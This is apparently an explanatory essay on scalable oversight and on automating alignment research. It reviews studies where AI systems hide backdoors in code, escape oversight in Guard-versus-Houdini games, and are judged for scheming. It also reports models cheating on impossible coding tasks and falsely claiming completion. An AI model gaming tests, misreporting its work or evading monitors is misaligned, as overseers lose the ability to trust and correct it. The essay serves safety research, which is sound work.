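| Material | Spotting: AI | Spotting: experts | Naming: AI | Naming: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
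| Arguments about computer programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Law, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

On the medical questions, the expert scored 0.55, not much better than the 0.44 that someone would have scored by approving every answer. But the 0.55 comes from a single clinician, and the researchers had picked the questions to be difficult. For surgery, a majority vote of three clinicians did as well as the best model. Experts also disagree about how to describe an error, which lowers their scores for naming it. An AI model decided whether each description matched.

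On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as several other models at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at naming the flaw. That would make it a poor critic, because a person who checked the part it wrongly criticized would find nothing wrong there and might then accept a faulty answer.

Both people and models struggled most with arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the real problem 40% of the time, and the human experts 26%. A correct conclusion seems to make both less likely to notice flaws in the reasoning behind it. In a debate, a judge could choose the correct answer because of a bad argument and so reward the debater for making it.

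### As the gap widens

Each of these experiments tests one pairing of judge and machine, so it can't show what happens as the gap in ability between them grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to estimate this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) by having AI models of different strengths play games against each other. In each game, a Guard tries to catch or stop a Houdini, which tries to escape oversight.

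The researchers gave every model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. As in chess, the gap between two ratings predicts the result:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here H is the Houdini's rating and G is the Guard's. With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to general ability, measured by how often users prefer a model's answers to those of other models. They assume that a model too weak to understand a game gains nothing from slightly more ability. Above some threshold, its rating rises linearly with general ability, then levels off once the model plays about as well as anyone can. The slopes matter most because if Guards gain more from extra ability than Houdinis do, oversight gets easier as both improve.

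In the debate game, where the Guard is the judge, better models were better judges but didn't win more often as debaters. When the task was to hide a harmful feature in a computer program, extra ability helped the attacker much more than the defender. This was because stronger attackers produced more programs that ran properly, not because they hid the feature any better.

A weak Guard can check a much stronger system in steps. It first checks a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the trusted Guard for the next one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose Guards have a 400-point rating advantage over equally able opponents, each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role, and the target is 400 points more able than the first Guard. Checking the target in one step works 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds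 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the overall chance drops to 52%. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, one step is best.

The table shows the estimated chance of success when the final system is 400 points stronger in general ability than the first Guard, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The Guard's task | Chance of success |
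|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful feature hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate barely helps, because its success rate is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, even though it looks far better than the others.

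The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from simple games played by models that the researchers had instructed to be hostile, and from straight lines extended beyond the data. The steps may not be independent, since a first Guard that misses a certain kind of deception could approve a successor that misses it too. All the Guards were AI models. A person could replace the first Guard, but would then have to rely on each system to check the next.

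## Alignment research, where errors may surface too late

AI companies hope to use a similar chain for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Each AI system would help to check the next. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve alignment for superhuman AI within four years. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) summarises the plan, which was to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. The team later collapsed, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, but Leike, who helped lead it, now heads alignment science at Anthropic and is still optimistic about the approach.

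The main argument for automating alignment research is speed. If AI does most of the work to make AI more capable while safety work depends on a small number of people, safety will probably fall behind. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks this would probably lead to disaster unless developers slow down a great deal or alignment turns out to need little work.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents of one generation might do alignment research on the next. Their results go into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next generation is to be scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their own successors. At first, agents write code and run experiments while people choose the questions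 and weigh the evidence. Later, agents propose new methods and draft the assessments, and people review the work much as a funding body reads reports on its grants.

*Automation collapse*, by Irving, Korbak and Hilton, describes a further level at which people stop checking the AI's work and trust its own assessment of whether it is right. Before that level, the plan depends on how well people can judge the research.

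### Errors that pass review

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it, because the research could be wrong even if it convinces everyone.

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Others are fuzzy, meaning that reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. People can judge some tasks well without clear criteria. For example, they can easily see whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

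Alignment research involves many such tasks because nobody can directly measure what matters most. A developer can't put a possibly dangerous system where it could do serious harm to see whether it does. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as scores on honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and someone has to decide how much these reveal about the system itself. Routine work also involves judgement. An agent testing a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model does.

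Human researchers also get such things wrong, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors by AI to be harder to catch. One reason is that developers train AI on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes 70 of those 80 and none of the others, 30 errors remain, and reviewers would notice only 10. The research has improved, but reviewers now catch 33% of its errors instead of 80%.

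Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. A reviewer who knew to look could easily catch this. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so they might recognise a test from details that no reviewer would think to check.

Eventually, alignment research may rely on arguments that people can't follow. An AI might use concepts that humans don't have, or rules of thumb it learned from more data than anyone could read. Mathematicians can accept a proof they don't understand because a proof assistant checks every step, but no such program can check whether an honesty test measures honesty.

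In most sciences, later work corrects earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers may not get this chance, because a developer might not discover that a safety assessment was wrong until after it has deployed a dangerous system. Carlsmith similarly argues that an error in research on making AI stronger may ruin a training run, which the company can try again, but an error in a safety assessment may be impossible to undo.

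The evidence for this argument is still indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task 29% of the time. They acknowledge that people can catch many such errors fairly easily today, so the argument is mainly a prediction about later systems.

Researchers who know that AI papers contain hidden errors could also trust all of them less. That would make false confidence less likely, but it would slow progress, since many AI papers might provide no more evidence than a few human ones. Researchers would also find it hard to judge how much less to trust the papers.

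### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound by its own standards. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence the next system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may be unsound.

They give no probabilities, so the ones here are invented. Suppose researchers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming, and each paper reports a test that it passed. A harmless system always passes. A scheming system passes half the time if the assumption behind the test is true, and always passes if it is false. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, so a scheming system passes any one test with probability

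0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55

If the ten papers rely on ten unrelated assumptions, a scheming system passes all ten tests with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system with ten passes is scheming is then

(0.2 × 0.0025) / (0.2 × 0.0025 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.06%

This is about 1 in 1,600. If all ten papers rely on the same assumption, a scheming system passes every test with probability

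0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 10.1%

The chance that the system is scheming is then about 1 in 41. Researchers who treated the papers as independent would underestimate that chance by a factor of almost 40.

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming, unrelated assumptions | Chance of scheming, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

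Taken alone, each paper is equally good evidence in both columns, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time can't find the problem. Adding 90 more papers that share the assumption would lower the risk only from 2.5% to 2.4%, while adding one paper with an unrelated assumption would lower it to about 1.4%.

AI agents may share more assumptions than human researchers do, because many are copies of one model or learned from the same data. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel gave about as much information as two independent votes. Some links between papers, such as a common technique, are easy to see, but others may be visible only across a larger group of papers and not in any pair.

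Safety engineers have a method for mapping such links as a network and calculating with them. It might help, but only with links that somebody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new papers that capture its findings. People could read these more carefully, and there would be fewer links to work out.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

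Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because people can judge research by whatever produced it (process-focused evaluation) as well as by its contents (output-focused evaluation). A reader might similarly trust a physics textbook because of its authors and reviewers.

Most real evaluations rely on both the output and what the evaluator knows about its source. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because this suspect probably couldn't invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. A manager whose code review catches only honest mistakes can still rely on it if she has good reason to think the programmer isn't hiding anything.

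People usually have this kind of evidence about their colleagues, but they have to collect it for AI. Carlsmith suggests studying how systems behave in a wide range of situations and developing tools to inspect their reasoning and internal activity. Records of the work can also help. When Queen and colleagues had an AI auditor look for altered claims in DiscoveryAgent's reports, its F1 score was 0.97 with the full records and 0.27 with only the report. But those claims contradicted the records, whereas if an agent had honestly misjudged what an experiment showed, its report and records would agree.

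Carlsmith also thinks much alignment research is ordinary experimental science. Researchers have found, for instance, that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in other ways. Other teams can repeat such an experiment, change it and test rival explanations, often faster and more cheaply than in biology. AI could therefore do much of this work while people could still check it well.

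Carlsmith calls the rest, such as identifying new dangers or choosing an overall strategy, conceptual research. As with philosophy, people have no answer to check it against, but Carlsmith thinks experiments could help them judge it better. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods, such as debate, help people find them.

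### Is research easier to judge than to do?

Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives a simpler reason for optimism, arguing that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, probably including alignment research. A paper for the NeurIPS conference may take more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet when the conference tested its own reviewing, two committees agreed on 77% of papers.

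That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the agreement was on rejections, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Leike acknowledged that the result is about what gets a paper into NeurIPS, which may differ from what advances knowledge.

Leike makes a stronger argument, that alignment research done by humans depends on evaluation too. If people couldn't recognise a good solution, a researcher who found one could never persuade anyone else to use it. Carlsmith answers that people judging a colleague's work usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. They may lack that evidence about an AI trained to win approval.

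Leike also named cases in which evaluation may be much harder, including work designed to fool the evaluator and code that nobody dares to run before reviewing it. Such code could be harder to check than to rewrite from scratch.

### How much of the work can be tested

By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike wrote that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. But Leike thought automated research could go ahead because researchers had found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment. For example, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 develop ideas and scored each idea by how much of a strong model's ability developers could bring out with only a weaker model supervising it.

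*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence for Leike's view. Teams of five AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Their best methods worked for all ten behaviours on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on larger models. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they tried about 150 methods per behaviour and learned from the results, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas.

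No one had to judge whether the agents' reasoning was sound, because the tests showed which methods worked. But people had chosen the tests, and that choice matters because methods that agents developed against only one test did not carry over to others. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a longer version of the study, warns that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

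Leike also wrote that decisions based on research taste take up very little of an alignment researcher's time. Critics of that post replied that researchers make small judgements throughout their work, so nobody can separate them out and check them. Leike answered that most of these judgements don't matter much, and that people will keep checking the important results for some time. But the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance, since a researcher might take only an afternoon to choose an assumption that ten papers share.

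The two sides also disagree about whether success at testable work carries over to work that can't be tested. Carlsmith suggests testing this on problems people can grade. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. A good result is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers should study this but doubt that they can yet rely on it. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn only to predict their flawed results. Success on level 2 is also weaker evidence about level 3 if the problems at the two levels differ in kind as well as difficulty.

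Leike and Carlsmith mostly consider an AI researcher of roughly human ability. Leike expects people to be able to read and understand its work, and would leave that system to work out how to align a superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues follow the plan through later generations of AI, whose work gets harder to read and where each assessment depends on the one before. Carlsmith accepts that assessing even a human-level system would need some conceptual judgement, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

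### Testing the people who check

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposed test of how well safety researchers catch errors, in which they would receive flawed AI outputs, or a flawed model, without being told. If they missed fairly simple flaws, they would be unlikely to find subtle ones. The proposal's author now thinks the original design mostly wouldn't work, though something similar might. In the closest existing experiment, several teams examined a model that researchers had tampered with, but this tested tools for inspecting models more than judgement about research.

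If people plant the errors in a test, a good score is harder to interpret than a bad one, because people probably plant the kinds of errors they know how to find. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an AI agent hide the errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with AI help, tries to catch them. They also suggest testing people and agents on finished research projects whose results the AI hasn't seen, and testing whether agents can combine evidence about linked events.

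None of these proposals seems to have produced a published result for alignment researchers. The closest evidence comes from other fields or from AI judges. In the DiscoveryAgent trial, four people who had only a paper and its code found one planted error between them in an hour. The shadow evaluations were more encouraging, but their graders had spent months on the same questions, and the papers had obvious faults.

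In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. Each pair contained a design from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with a flaw added, usually by changing only about 2% of the text. The judge saw each pair twice, in both orders, and had to pick the sound design both times to succeed. Guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9%. The researchers had removed pairs that were easy for several models. Human validators estimated that only 86% of the pairs were valid, so even a perfect judge might score only about 90%.

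The models often chose a flawed design because it looked more specific, more open or more conventional. In one case, the flawed design had a disclosed leak that let a small amount of forbidden information into the experiment. The model chose it on the grounds that a disclosed leak was better than a procedure the other design left unspecified.
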